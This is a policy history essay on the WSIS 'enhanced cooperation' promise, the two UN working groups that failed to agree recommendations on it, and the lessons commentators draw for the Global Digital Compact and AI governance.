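# "Enhanced cooperation" at the World Summit on the Information Society as a warning of deadlock in AI governance

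## What the Tunis Agenda promised, and three ways of reading it

"Enhanced cooperation" is the process that governments promised in the Tunis Agenda, the main text they adopted in November 2005 at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). It would let every government take part "on an equal footing" in international public policy on the internet, but the governments named no body to run it. Two UN working groups later tried to settle what the promise required, and both ended without recommendations. IT for Change, an Indian non-profit that works on digital technology and global justice, is among those who now cite this record when judging the UN's newer processes on artificial intelligence. Some veterans of the internet debate also draw the connection, including Anriette Esterhuysen of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil society network. At a UN panel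 in July 2025, whose transcript appears in Digital Watch's *Enhanced Cooperation in the Digital Age* (2025), she recalled that American oversight of the internet's naming system had been a major concern in 2005 and said that decisions about AI are a major concern now.

### The dispute over oversight

WSIS met twice, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Its hardest subject was control of what negotiators called critical internet resources: domain names, the numerical IP addresses that identify machines, the root servers at the top of the naming system, and the protocols that computers use to communicate over the network. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit in California, coordinated the names and addresses. In 2005 the US government oversaw this work under a 1998 memorandum of understanding, as the internet governance scholar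 Wolfgang Kleinwächter recounts in CircleID's *Enhanced Cooperation in Internet Governance* (2013).

Other governments objected most to US control of the root zone file, the master list of top-level domains such as .org or .fr. Nobody could add, change or delete an entry without the US government's authorisation. Some governments wanted to move this power to an intergovernmental body such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Others thought the existing system worked well and saw no reason to change it.

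The Geneva summit could not settle the matter and asked the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, to set up a group to study it. The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005), or WGIG, had 40 members from governments, companies and civil society, and met four times in Geneva. It agreed to define internet governance as the work of governments, the private sector and civil society, each in their own role, in developing and applying "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programmes" for the internet. The governments in Tunis copied this definition almost word for word into paragraph 34 of their Agenda. The WGIG also agreed that the world needed a new forum for discussion, and that no single government should have a pre-eminent role.

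The group offered four models for who should replace that government. Three provided for a new council of governments, with varying powers over ICANN. The other had no oversight organisation and suggested, at most, a larger role for ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, through which governments advise the corporation. *Text on Enhanced Cooperation* (Neves, 2025) reproduces an email in which Kleinwächter, a member of the group, later described who wanted what. By his account, the EU favoured a council that would decide only matters of principle, developing countries wanted a new UN organisation, and the United States wanted no change. Non-governmental participants wanted to end the American role without putting other governments in its place, an option that does not appear as a separate model in the WGIG's report.

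### Paragraphs 69 to 71

In paragraph 69 of the Tunis Agenda, governments recognised "the need for enhanced cooperation in the future". This cooperation should enable every government to play its part, as an equal of the others, in international public policy on the internet. It does not cover "day-to-day technical and operational matters" that have no effect on international public policy. The European Commission (2006) traced this limit to the EU's negotiating position. Which technical matters affect policy is open to argument, since deleting a country's domain from the root zone is a small edit to a file and also a political act.

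Paragraph 70 sets the one definite task for enhanced cooperation, which "should include the development of globally-applicable principles" for public policy on critical internet resources. Governments should use "relevant international organizations" to develop these principles. The Tunis Agenda also calls on the organisations that perform essential internet tasks, without naming ICANN or any other, to help create an environment in which such principles could emerge.

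Under paragraph 71, the UN Secretary-General was to start the process, involving all relevant organisations, by the end of the first quarter of 2006. All stakeholders would take part "in their respective roles", and the work would move as fast as legal process allowed. The next sentence adds that relevant organisations "should commence a process towards enhanced cooperation". It is unclear whether this means the Secretary-General's process or a set of separate ones. The two instructions reflect a disagreement among the negotiators. APC reported from Tunis that Saudi Arabia, Iran and China wanted the Secretary-General to lead, while Australia and the United States insisted on a role for international organisations that they did not identify. The same unnamed organisations were to provide annual performance reports, but the paragraph does not specify who should receive the reports or what they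 should measure.

The three paragraphs do not establish a body in which governments would meet. They contain no decision rule, so it is unclear whether governments would vote or need consensus, and whether companies and civil society would help make decisions or only take part in discussion. They also include no condition for declaring the process complete.

The same governments could be specific when they agreed. In paragraph 72 they asked the Secretary-General to convene the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual discussion forum open to all stakeholders, by the second quarter of 2006, and gave it a twelve-point mandate. In paragraph 77 they added that the IGF would have no oversight function and that its work would be non-binding. The forum therefore could not supply what the paragraphs on enhanced cooperation lacked.

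### A compromise on the eve of the summit

The negotiators left these gaps because they could not otherwise agree. David Hendon, a senior British civil servant, led the negotiations for the EU because the United Kingdom held its rotating presidency. In September 2005 he had presented the EU's call for "a new cooperation model", which the US delegation received badly. Talks resumed in Tunis on 13 November, three days before the summit opened.

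Hendon, in *From Oversight to Enhanced Cooperation*, recalls chairing a "somewhat despairing" EU meeting over Monday's lunch break and seeing no way forward. He then thought that agreement would need language that no country owned and different people could interpret flexibly. He dictated three ideas to a colleague, Martin Boyle: governments must be able to influence matters of proper policy interest to them; the organisations running the internet should create the means for that; and the WGIG's proposed forum would let companies and civil society debate the issues with governments. The IGF and enhanced cooperation thus entered the final negotiations as parts of a single deal. Boyle took the draft to the Americans, and a Uruguayan member of the WGIG, Raúl Echeberría, sounded out Brazil, which spoke informally for the governments on the other side. Both replied that they could possibly accept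 it.

The chair, Ambassador Masood Khan of Pakistan, then worked the proposal into a text of his own. Delegates went through it six times, according to the World Summit on the Information Society's *Report of the Resumed Session of the Third Meeting* (2006), and agreed to it on the evening of Tuesday 15 November. Hendon remembers Iran being the last to withdraw its reservation.

A Cuban participant at the 2025 panel, who had been in the negotiating room, told much the same story and called Hendon "the real intellectual author" of the phrase, though he wrongly described Hendon as a diplomat. He said one group of governments wanted to put into practice the principle in paragraph 35 that policy authority over internet issues is "the sovereign right of States", and the others would not accept any mechanism for doing so. The compromise acknowledged the right, created the IGF, and left the mechanism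 for later.

Accounts differ on where the term "enhanced cooperation" came from. Kleinwächter traces it to EU treaties, where it means that some member states go further than the rest, as with the Schengen agreement on open borders. Hendon writes that he devised the term on the spot and liked it because it had "no hidden baggage". His account is first-hand, though an EU negotiator could easily have had the treaty phrase at the back of his mind. In any case, the EU meaning fits poorly with a promise about all governments on an equal footing.

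Both sides immediately claimed victory. The European Commission welcomed "enhanced intergovernmental cooperation" in a statement carried in Scoop's *EU brokers deal on progressive internationalisation of Internet governance*, although the word "intergovernmental" does not appear in paragraphs 69 to 71. The United States had refused throughout to negotiate on its oversight of ICANN, as APC noted, and kept that oversight until 2016.

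### Drake's three readings

William Drake, another member of the WGIG, compared its definition with the later fate of enhanced cooperation in a statement to a UN consultation in July 2025, published on CircleID as *Just Say What You Mean* (2025). He argued that the definition covered the "who, what and how" of internet governance, calmed the debate somewhat, and has served as agreed UN language ever since. Enhanced cooperation never got an agreed definition. The comparison is fair, but the WGIG had an easier job, because governments could accept a description of internet governance without deciding who should supervise ICANN. When the same 40 people turned to supervision, they produced four models and left open the question that enhanced cooperation was later meant to address.

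Drake distinguishes three readings that have competed since. The first holds that enhanced cooperation is a multistakeholder effort to which governments, companies, civil society and technical bodies all contribute, and that much of it is already happening. ICANN took this view when UN officials consulted ten organisations. Its reply, in the United Nations' *Enhanced cooperation on public policy issues pertaining to the Internet* (2009), praised the evolution of existing organisations and warned against "a single controlling mechanism". Most of the ten held similar views. Paragraph 71 supports this reading because it involves all stakeholders. Paragraph 69 fits it less well, because it places the need for enhanced cooperation "in the future" and refers to enabling only governments.

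Another group sees enhanced cooperation as a purely intergovernmental process for letting governments participate equally in existing organisations. The instruction in paragraph 70 to use relevant international organisations fits this reading well. ITU came close to it in its reply to the UN, arguing that suitable intergovernmental bodies already existed and that improving them was better than creating new ones. But ITU also proposed a structure, with itself in a leading role, that would give all countries an equal say over critical internet resources, so its position leaned towards new arrangements as well. Paragraph 60 is a difficulty for relying on existing bodies, because governments acknowledged there that many issues were "not adequately addressed by the current mechanisms".

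The most ambitious reading is that the phrase mandates a new intergovernmental organisation with broad authority over the internet. Kummer (2012), in *Internet Governance*, observed that some countries were using the term to press for a new UN body. They can cite the sovereign right in paragraph 35 and paragraph 61, where governments wrote that a process "could envisage creation of a suitable framework or mechanisms, where justified". But paragraph 61 at most permits a new organisation, paragraphs 69 to 71 do not instruct anyone to found one, and Drake thinks consensus on one is impossible.

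People who hold these views disagree even about what would count as evidence. In 2009 ICANN signed an agreement with UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, on the use of many languages online. The following year, contributors to a UN consultation cited it as an example of enhanced cooperation. IT for Change's *Response to the questionnaire issued by CSTD Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* treated such claims as a misuse of the term. IT for Change held that the promise was of "a standing mechanism" for public policy, with all governments on an equal footing, and that a non-binding agreement between two organisations fell far short of this.

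### The cybercrime convention as a test

The UN cybercrime convention is a harder case, because governments negotiated it within the UN and its subject is plainly part of internet policy. The WGIG had already listed cybercrime among the issues for which the form of global cooperation was "not well defined", and in paragraph 40 of the Tunis Agenda governments called for more effective international tools against it.

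If enhanced cooperation means equal participation in existing bodies, the convention is a very clear example. Kleinwächter, in the email that Neves reproduces, cites it as a case of what paragraph 69 called for, alongside UN talks on cybersecurity and autonomous weapons. But this equality is formal. Esterhuysen pointed out at the 2025 panel that governments with few resources cannot take part in several negotiations at once, and a vote is worth less to a delegation that could not attend the drafting.

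Under the multistakeholder reading, the convention counts only partly as enhanced cooperation. Esterhuysen called it an illustration of enhanced cooperation but added that it could have had "much more multistakeholder engagement". Someone who sees involving all stakeholders as the central promise would find the negotiation a poor example, even if the treaty is one part of a wider effort.

The convention does not count for those who expect a new organisation, because it deals with one subject and sets up no body with general authority over internet policy. The Cuban participant said in 2025 that the promise remained unfulfilled, and asked for an intergovernmental space within WSIS. But he did not insist on a new institution, and would accept using the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), which follows up on WSIS, if it received a stronger mandate.

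The one task that governments specified in Tunis, in paragraph 70, was to develop principles for critical internet resources, and a treaty on crime does not supply them. Someone who accepts the convention as an example of enhanced cooperation can therefore still hold that the promise is unfulfilled.

### Consultations from 2006 to 2012

The UN spent seven years consulting on what the phrase meant. In 2006 the Secretary-General's special adviser, Nitin Desai, who had chaired the WGIG, held separate talks with each stakeholder group. UN officials later collected reports from the ten organisations but found progress hard to measure because, as the United Nations admitted in 2009, nobody had practical guidance on what an enhanced level of cooperation was. An open consultation in late 2010 drew 85 written and oral contributions. The United Nations' *Renforcement de la coopération sur les questions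 de politiques publiques nationales* (2011), the French text of the Secretary-General's report on that consultation, records a split between those who wanted deliberation among governments and those who saw cooperation in many forms, with all stakeholders involved. The CSTD's chair held a one-day meeting in May 2012 to look for a shared understanding. The United Nations' *Outcome of the meeting on enhanced cooperation on public policy issues* (2012) records that the Commission could not reach consensus even on whether the chair's account of that day was accurate and balanced. In December 2012 the General Assembly invited the chair to set up a working group, which, according to UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body, first met on 30 and 31 May 2013.

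## How the two working groups ended without recommendations

### The first group, 2013–2014

In resolution 67/195, the General Assembly asked the first working group to collect views from all member states and other stakeholders, and to recommend how to "fully implement" the promises made in Tunis. The group had to report to the CSTD in May 2014. Its members came from governments, companies and civil society, and observers could attend. Its chair, Peter Major of Hungary, wanted to work by consensus, so that a text would pass only if nobody objected. According to UNCTAD's *Transcript Third Meeting Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2014), he planned to put any remaining differences in an annex, but thought it "very, very unlikely" that he would need one.

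The group met for a day and a half in May 2013. Two smaller teams, run by Brazil and India, drew up categories of questions, and the full group turned them into a questionnaire of "17 plus 1" questions. In November the members sorted the replies into five topics, and Major asked for draft recommendations. Eight governments, one civil society member and one business member met the deadline, and Major said he would have expected a bit more.

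The November meeting also set up a "correspondence group", led by Phil Rushton and Joy Liddicoat, to list internet policy issues and the international bodies that already dealt with them. According to Digital Watch, Major recalled at the July 2025 panel that the working group identified seven clusters of issues. Such a list could have narrowed the dispute, because any issue listed without a body would suggest a gap. But Kavouss Arasteh, a participant, complained that only three governments had contributed on some issues, too few to represent everyone.

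Major hoped to finish at the third meeting, on 24–28 February 2014. By the Wednesday the members were arguing over the table of contents. The outline placed a separate section before the recommendations on how existing and proposed mechanisms related to intergovernmental bodies. According to UNCTAD's transcript of that day, the United States objected that this gave one of the five topics more prominence than the others. Sweden and Mexico also wanted to merge the section with another or delete it. Saudi Arabia and Iran wanted to keep it, and Iran argued that readers would understand the recommendations better if they first read about the current situation.

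This reflected a disagreement about whether governments needed anything new. *UN Internet Governance Discussion* (Hill, 2014) lists the options one side had in mind: a new intergovernmental agency, a larger role for ITU, or a framework convention. The other side thought that existing forums were making progress and that more intergovernmental involvement could stifle innovation or even free expression. Hill, a former ITU official, favoured new mechanisms himself, but his summary of the opposing case matches what its supporters said in later meetings.

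The February meeting produced some agreed text, which by Hill's account essentially encouraged everyone to keep discussing the issues and encouraged developing countries to take part. Members disagreed even about the status of this text, because some held that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed".

The group arranged a fourth meeting for the spring, which also produced no recommendations. Its three-page report, the United Nations' *CSTD working group to examine the mandate of WSIS regarding enhanced cooperation* (2014), is dated 8 May.

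The CSTD secretariat turned the mapping of issues into a report, *Mapping of international Internet public policy issues*, which India cited at the CSTD's session in May 2015. *A mixed bag of results for Internet governance at CSTD 18th Session* (Dickinson, 2015) reports India's argument that the mapping showed mechanisms for enhanced cooperation on some issues but none on many others. Both camps could find support in that finding. But the governments at the session could not agree on a new resolution about WSIS, so they reused the previous year's with a few changes and did not mention the mapping.

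### A second mandate

The General Assembly tried again at the ten-year review of WSIS in December 2015. In resolution 70/125, governments acknowledged "some progress" towards enhanced cooperation (paragraph 64), noted their "divergent views" and asked the CSTD's chair to set up another group (paragraph 65). The mandate changed from recommending how to "fully implement" enhanced cooperation to recommending how to "further implement" it.

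The change from "fully" to "further" favoured those who thought that enhanced cooperation was already happening. The US delegate later argued that the ten-year review had settled this point. Parminder Jeet Singh of IT for Change, a member of the group, complained that governments had diluted the original task. Paragraph 65 also required the group to take into account the "diverse views" of all stakeholders. Cuba and Russia later read this as an instruction to include those views in the report, while the United States held that the group's job was to make recommendations rather than list options.

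The second group had 22 member states and 20 other members from business, civil society, the technical and academic communities, and international organisations. Benedicto Fonseca Filho, a Brazilian ambassador, chaired it after Major talked him out of his reservations. It met five times in Geneva between September 2016 and January 2018.

The first meeting took place on 30 September 2016, the day before the IANA transition, when US government oversight of the internet's central naming and numbering functions ended. The transition removed the main grievance of 2005 before the group had discussed any substance. Jimson Olufuye, a business member from Nigeria, argued at the 2025 panel that it had largely resolved the problem. However, it did not end the demand for a new body. *Analysis Of The Working Group On Enhanced Cooperation On Public Policy Issues* (Hill, 2018) lists the main grievances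 as the digital divide, spam, security and privacy, and says people raised ICANN's position under US jurisdiction "at times".

At its first meeting the group agreed on two guiding questions: what the "high level characteristics" of enhanced cooperation are, and what kind of recommendations to consider. Fonseca recorded 37 responses, according to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Report of the Chair of the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2018). On the first question, members found common ground on qualities that any institution could adopt, such as transparency and inclusiveness. The second question led to proposals for a new institution, which members disagreed about.

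### Who wanted a new body

On the last day of the final meeting, Canada's delegate said that Cuba, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Singh had demanded a new mechanism from the start. Saudi Arabia disputed that the demand dated from the start. Iran and Hill also wanted a new mechanism, and Singh supported the demand by citing a statement from the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN. India wanted to send the General Assembly a range of options, including contradictory ones, and its delegate said that two opposite proposals do not cancel out like plus X and minus X.

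The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada opposed a new body. So did the business members who spoke through ICC BASIS, the International Chamber of Commerce's internet policy initiative. Civil society was divided. Anriette Esterhuysen of APC had proposed a mechanism inside the IGF but gave it up as a compromise.

Fonseca opened the final meeting, on 29 January 2018, by saying that the whole group would not accept a new body "at this point in time". In UNCTAD's *Fifth Meeting Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2018), he presented a draft with 13 recommendations he considered broadly agreed and three contested ones that relied on existing institutions. The contested ones included a dedicated discussion in the General Assembly, an open-ended working group under the CSTD, and a larger supporting role for the IGF.

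These smaller steps divided the group too:

- **The General Assembly:** Singh and Saudi Arabia wanted the discussion there. Saudi Arabia pointed out that paragraph 71 of the Tunis Agenda gave the process to the UN Secretary-General and did not mention the CSTD. The United States opposed a dedicated discussion, arguing that the Assembly had given the follow-up of WSIS to the CSTD.
- **The CSTD:** Egypt supported a working group there, arguing that developing countries would struggle to follow one debate in New York and another in Geneva. Cuba wanted both. The United Kingdom and Canada accepted that the CSTD should monitor progress, but refused a new working group.
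- **The IGF:** Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands supported asking it to involve governments more. Saudi Arabia objected that the IGF and enhanced cooperation were separate processes.

Members disagreed even over the recommendations that had supposedly been agreed. The third recommended that further work on enhanced cooperation take account of existing work and support existing forums. On 30 January, according to UNCTAD's transcript, the United States proposed adding that further work should avoid duplication. Saudi Arabia wanted to add that the process "could envisage the creation of a suitable framework or mechanisms", which is nearly the wording of paragraph 61 of the Tunis Agenda. Hill asked for a reference to gaps, and Fonseca complained that the group was going backwards.

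Singh explained the next day why such a mild sentence mattered. The General Assembly had asked how to further implement enhanced cooperation, so governments would treat whatever the group recommended as the answer. If the list covered only improvements to existing forums, it would become the definition of enhanced cooperation, and the demand for a new institution would remain only as background. Fonseca tried to answer the objection by deleting "existing" from the sentence. He thought the recommendations were neutral because a future body could follow them just as a current one could. He was right about most of the individual sentences, but Singh objected to the list as a whole.

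### How consensus worked in the room

The group did not vote, and government and non-government members had equal status, so a business association could block a text as easily as a state could. Observers had no formal say, but Saudi Arabia, apparently an observer, protested when it was left out of a count of objections. Fonseca replied that overriding an observer state would only produce an "artificial consensus", because the state could object again at the CSTD.

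Members also disagreed about what consensus applied to. Cuba held that consensus covered the whole document, so the report should not separate agreed paragraphs from disputed ones. The European Union wanted to give the agreed recommendations more prominence. Hill repeated the rule from 2014 that nothing was agreed until everything was. Under this rule, a member could accept a paragraph for months and still withdraw support if the final package lacked something else it wanted.

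This is a rough account of the last afternoon, 31 January. Fonseca presented a third draft with 11 recommendations. He had moved the disputed proposals into a new section on "key issues", which described the arguments about new institutions. Singh rejected the recommendations. Cuba asked for ten deletions, including the heading "recommendations", and wanted to replace "recommends" with "discussed". Russia wanted to delete, move or rebalance recommendations 4 to 9.

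Several members were surprised, including Mexico and Lea Kaspar, a civil society member, who said they had thought the recommendations were agreed. Fonseca told them that everyone had accepted the list at some point, but that some had made their acceptance depend on other things that mattered more to them. The US delegate complained that one group edited its proposals to find a middle ground, while the other asked for its own to go into the report unchanged whenever anyone objected.

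ICC BASIS would not support a document without the recommendations. Canada could accept some description of the disagreement but wanted to cut it from 14 paragraphs to two. Australia, attending as an observer, complained that the draft gave long arguments for new institutions and about six words against them.

### Recommendation 12

That evening, delegates from the United Kingdom and Cuba jointly proposed removing the key issues section and recommendation 2, and acknowledging in one sentence that views still differed. They also proposed a twelfth recommendation, that governments and everyone else involved keep looking for ways to advance enhanced cooperation, "including the possibility of new institutional approaches". Cuba then asked to add "within the U.N. system".

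This was the closest the group came to a deal. The new sentence would have recorded a consensus that a new institution was possible, without creating one. Switzerland's delegate thought it changed the meaning of all the other recommendations, but still urged the group to accept it. The US delegate was uncomfortable with parts of the package but willing to pursue it. UNCTAD's transcript of the day shows that four participants objected strongly, for opposing reasons.

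| Participant | Objection | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| ICC BASIS | Could not support "institutional approaches within the U.N. system" | "New innovative approaches" |
| European Union | Found the reference to the UN system problematic | "Within the U.N. and elsewhere", or no reference to the UN |
| Russia | Considered recommendation 12 too weak, denied that there was consensus on 4 to 9, and opposed removing the key issues section | Wider use of intergovernmental formats and UN organisations, with governments making policy in consultation with others |
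| Saudi Arabia | Opposed removing the key issues section and considered the list unbalanced | An annual General Assembly debate and changes to the other recommendations |

After another break, the United Kingdom presented a revised text. Recommendation 12 no longer mentioned new institutional approaches. To answer Russia, the text added a recommendation with a line from paragraph 35 of the Tunis Agenda saying that intergovernmental organisations should continue to have "a facilitating role" in coordinating internet policy. Two sentences setting out the opposing views replaced the key issues section.

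Cuba had co-written the original, but its delegate called the revision "totally unacceptable". Singh asked the group to restore the missing words, and Iran would accept the recommendation only if it mentioned a mechanism in the UN system. Germany said it could make no further concessions, and the European Union complained that the group was returning to a text it had accepted only in exchange for a shorter account of the disagreement.

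Russia also wanted to add the phrase "in their respective roles and responsibilities" after every mention of stakeholders. The British delegate counted nine places. Germany's delegate searched the Tunis Agenda and found 38 uses of "stakeholders" but only five of "roles and responsibilities". The phrase mattered because governments that claim sole authority over public policy use it to limit everyone else's role.

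By then the group was also losing members. Hill had left at lunchtime and asked Singh to represent his views. Esterhuysen and Kaspar left for the airport before the evening session, and the interpreters had already gone home. On her way out, Kaspar asked Singh how having no report would keep the conversation going, if that was what he wanted. Singh had already said that he would rather carry on the fight for ten years than accept a definition he opposed.

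Fonseca gave up at about half past midnight. He said both sides sincerely believed they had compromised, because they disagreed even about what the group was for. Some saw enhanced cooperation as a tool and others as a mechanism. Shamika Sirimanne, the head of the CSTD secretariat, wondered aloud whether taxpayers should pay for a third attempt.

The report that went to the CSTD in May 2018 was therefore Fonseca's own. In it he described the five meetings, said the group had decided not to submit recommendations, and blamed the "complexity and political sensitivity of the topic" for the failure of both groups. The proposals and transcripts remain on the CSTD's website.

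### Three versions of the ending

Participants have given different accounts of the outcome. At the 2025 panel, Vladimir Minkin of Russia said 12 recommendations had been practically agreed and asked why everyone had forgotten them. Olufuye recalled that one country had blocked a nearly unanimous solution, and he put support for using the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) at 99.9%. Fonseca, however, in his report to the CSTD, described "persistent differences" over the nature, objectives and scope of enhanced cooperation.

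Minkin's figure of 12 probably comes from the UK–Cuba list, which was numbered up to 12 but had only 11 recommendations after number 2 was removed. His account conflicts with what Russia's own delegate said that night. When asked which recommendations had consensus, she named 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11, and added "let's try 12". Minkin has a point about the content, since few people objected to advice such as sharing knowledge or helping developing countries take part. But his government was among those that refused to adopt the list.

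Olufuye's version is also partly right. At one point that evening the US delegate said only Russia opposed removing the key issues section. But Saudi Arabia shared that objection, and ICC BASIS and the European Union had problems with recommendation 12. Cuba, Iran and Singh then rejected the revised text. There was no near-unanimity about the CSTD either, since Singh and Saudi Arabia preferred the General Assembly and Cuba wanted both. Olufuye may be relying partly on what others told him, since he does not speak in the transcript of the last day, when another business member, Marilyn Cade, relayed his views.

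Fonseca's version fits the transcripts best, although it leaves out the apparent progress from the UK–Cuba proposal. The British delegate identified two remaining obstacles that evening, the wording of recommendation 12 and the way the report presented the opposing views. But Russia and Saudi Arabia also contested other recommendations, and the revised text meant to remove those two obstacles prompted new demands.

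## What the failure is said to teach about the Global Digital Compact and AI

In September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact (GDC), a UN agreement on digital technology and AI. During the negotiations, an essay in Bot Populi (2024), an online publication that carries IT for Change's commentary, cited the working groups' failure in a critique of the fourth draft. Richard Hill, who had wanted a new mechanism in the second working group, is thanked in the essay for reviewing it.

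IT for Change had raised the subject before. At the IGF in 2023, Nandini Chami apparently criticised the plans for the Compact for having little connection to enhanced cooperation, though the account in Digital Watch's *A Global Compact for Digital Justice* (2023) is an automatic summary and hard to follow in places.

### The essay's argument

The part of the essay that deals with enhanced cooperation rests on four premises:

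1. The two working groups "disbanded without any consensus on a common set of ground norms" for internet policy.
2. The lack of norms suited powerful states and companies. The writers cite unnamed commentators who found the failure unsurprising, because existing arrangements had always served US strategic interests and large US technology firms. Without agreed norms, powerful countries could also pick the forum they preferred. The United States, for example, treated data governance as a matter for trade policy until late 2023.
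3. The GDC reaffirms enhanced cooperation but sets no agenda for it. Governments still have no effective multilateral response to issues that the WGIG listed in 2005, such as data protection and consumer rights.
4. The GDC leaves open who will shape decisions on data and AI. It gives data governance to a new CSTD working group without settling how the group will be made up. Two facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, are to draw up the terms of reference for a scientific panel on AI. They will do so through an intergovernmental process and consult other stakeholders, but the draft does not explain how the consultations will affect what governments decide.

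The writers conclude that the GDC's new mechanisms "risk undercutting public interest". They warn of "elite capture", in which a process works but serves the companies taking part. They do not predict deadlock, though a reader might infer from the first and fourth premises together that the new bodies will also break up without agreement. The essay closes with a comparison to COVAX, the partnership that bought COVID-19 vaccines for poorer countries. COVAX operated, but the writers object that it left the patent rules in place. They might reply that capture and deadlock benefit the same people, since companies carry on as before when governments agree on nothing.

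The history supports some of these premises better than others. The General Assembly had asked the working groups how to implement enhanced cooperation, a procedural question, so their failure is only indirect evidence about norms for internet policy. Unclear membership was not their problem either, since the second group had a fixed membership and still failed. The main difficulty in 2018 was that members disagreed about what they were supposed to produce. Settling the data group's make-up in advance would not have addressed that kind of disagreement, to which the missing agenda is a closer parallel.

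The record also supports the essay's more general criticism of the GDC. The essay calls the GDC's approach "laissez-faire" for assuming that open dialogue among states, companies and civil society will produce a consensus in the public interest. The second group held that kind of dialogue for 16 months, and its members were further apart on the last night than they had been that afternoon.

### How the phrase returned to the Compact

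The third draft of the GDC, from July 2024, did not mention enhanced cooperation. Sweden and Zambia, which led the negotiations, circulated it under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects, and some governments did. The talks were closed to everyone except governments, so outsiders learned what had changed only when an unofficial copy of the fourth draft became public on 28 August. *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), an analysis by DNSRF, a research organisation that follows internet governance, lists the return of "enhanced cooperation" among the main changes.

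The new sentence reaffirmed that internet governance should follow the outcomes of the Geneva and Tunis summits, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation". It appears word for word in the adopted text, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, although governments were still editing other passages. According to DNSRF, the fourth draft would have allowed restrictions on internet access that complied with national legislation and international law, whereas in the final version governments commit to "refrain from Internet shutdowns".

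In the adopted Compact, governments made four commitments on internet governance: to promote an open internet, support the IGF, prevent fragmentation and refrain from shutdowns. None of them concerns enhanced cooperation, so the essay's complaint about the missing agenda applies to the adopted text too.

People on the other side of the old dispute also disliked the sentence. DNSRF warned that it "reopens the door" to alternative bodies and could signal new attempts to move internet governance into intergovernmental settings. eTrade for all's commentary *Looking Beyond the Global Digital Compact* expressed disappointment that governments had included a term with no universally recognised definition. These critics agree with IT for Change that the sentence has no settled meaning, but DNSRF feared what governments might decide it meant, whereas IT for Change wanted them to define it.

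### Four explanations of the failure

William Drake blames the failure on the lack of a definition. In his July 2025 statement to a UN consultation, published by CircleID, he called the Tunis wording "purposefully ambiguous" and argued that "enhanced cooperation" had become "a lightning rod for deep geopolitical differences". He advises governments that advocate it to make clear that they do not want a new intergovernmental organisation. If they want developing countries to have more influence in existing institutions, he says, they should say so and explain what that involves.

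This explanation fits the first working group well, since its members could not agree on a table of contents. It fits the second less well, because by 2018 everyone in the room knew which members wanted a new mechanism, and their opponents understood the demand well enough to reject it. Drake's advice also goes beyond clarification, because it asks one side to give up its main demand. It can work only with governments that have already done so. Drake thinks some important governments have changed their positions since the last debates, and the Cuban participant who said in July 2025 that he would accept a stronger CSTD is an example.

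IT for Change and the commentators cited in the Bot Populi essay attribute the failure to the interests of those who benefit from existing arrangements. There is good evidence for part of this. The members who opposed a new body could wait without losing anything, because a failed negotiation left those arrangements in place.

But interests better explain why no new institution was created than why no recommendations were made. On the last night of the 2018 talks, the US delegate was willing to pursue the UK–Cuba compromise, and IT for Change's own Parminder Jeet Singh was among those who rejected the revised version. The essay doesn't mention that he rejected it, so a reader could easily think that only defenders of the existing system prevented agreement.

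The essay recommends deciding issue by issue which stakeholders should take part and in what role, and creating a mechanism to weigh their competing interests. Its ultimate goal is a binding "global digital constitutionalism" based on human rights, which it acknowledges would be hard to achieve. Powerful states that would not accept a new forum for discussion seem unlikely to accept binding rules unless their interests or the pressure on them changes.

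Peter Major, who chaired the first group, told the July 2025 panel that "we cannot work in a consensus way", according to Digital Watch. He favoured having a working group set out the options without ranking them, as the WGIG had done. He had changed his mind since 2014, when he aimed for consensus.

Major is right that the rule made failure likely. However, a report of unranked options, which India had wanted in 2018, would not have been neutral, because listing a new UN body among them would have kept the proposal on the General Assembly's agenda. One side wanted that outcome and the other was trying to avoid it.

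The WGIG proposed four models for oversight, but governments in Tunis could not choose among them, so the deadlock continued at the summit. Still, the WGIG produced a usable report, and its proposal for a forum became part of the deal in Tunis. The second working group left no comparable document for later negotiators.

Jimson Olufuye, the business member from Nigeria, would go further than Major and let governments vote. He had watched them do so at the CSTD in April 2025 and asked why nobody had done it in 2018. A vote in 2018 would have produced a result, but the states that lost might not have cooperated. In CircleID's *WSIS+20*, Wolfgang Kleinwächter seems to describe the same April 2025 vote and notes that the United States opposed the resolution.

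Olufuye's main explanation is that the original grievance no longer exists. He takes enhanced cooperation to mean better cooperation on managing critical internet resources, which he thinks the IANA transition settled. He says any remaining issues can go to the CSTD, which he believes already has a mandate over international public policy. He also opposes a new institution on practical grounds, because businesses have limited resources and do not want to pay to follow another one.

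The timing is a problem for his account, because the second group did nearly all its work after the transition and failed anyway. If US oversight had been the whole dispute, the group should have had a much easier task than its predecessor. Major was more cautious at the same panel. He agreed that one of the main reasons for enhanced cooperation had disappeared, but recalled that people then split over whether they still needed it. Some argued that they did, citing cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and e-commerce. He thought existing forums might be enough for these subjects, perhaps with some coordination between them.

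Olufuye could still be right that the transition removed the most urgent part of the problem. Anriette Esterhuysen agreed that American oversight of ICANN is no longer a major concern, but added that it might become one again "because governments change".

The four explanations are compatible, and the second group's failure is best explained by combining three of them. The members had different interests, the consensus rule let each of them block the text, and the open mandate made even mild recommendations look like a decision about what had been promised in Tunis. The IANA transition helps explain why the topics changed, but not why the talks failed.

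### Whether to revive the phrase

Governments reviewed WSIS in 2025, after twenty years, and people gave them opposite advice based on the same history. In comments dated 3 October, *Zero draft of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document* (2025), the Global Digital Justice Forum asked governments to give enhanced cooperation more prominence. The Forum is a coalition of civil society organisations, and IT for Change is a leading member.

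The Forum asked governments to reaffirm enhanced cooperation as "distinct yet complementary" to the IGF. It also asked for two standing items on the CSTD's agenda. The first would let governments discuss internet policy issues relevant to enhanced cooperation. The Forum's reason was that such issues had grown with big data and generative AI. The second would cover how governments carry out the GDC's commitments on data and AI, in consultation with all stakeholders.

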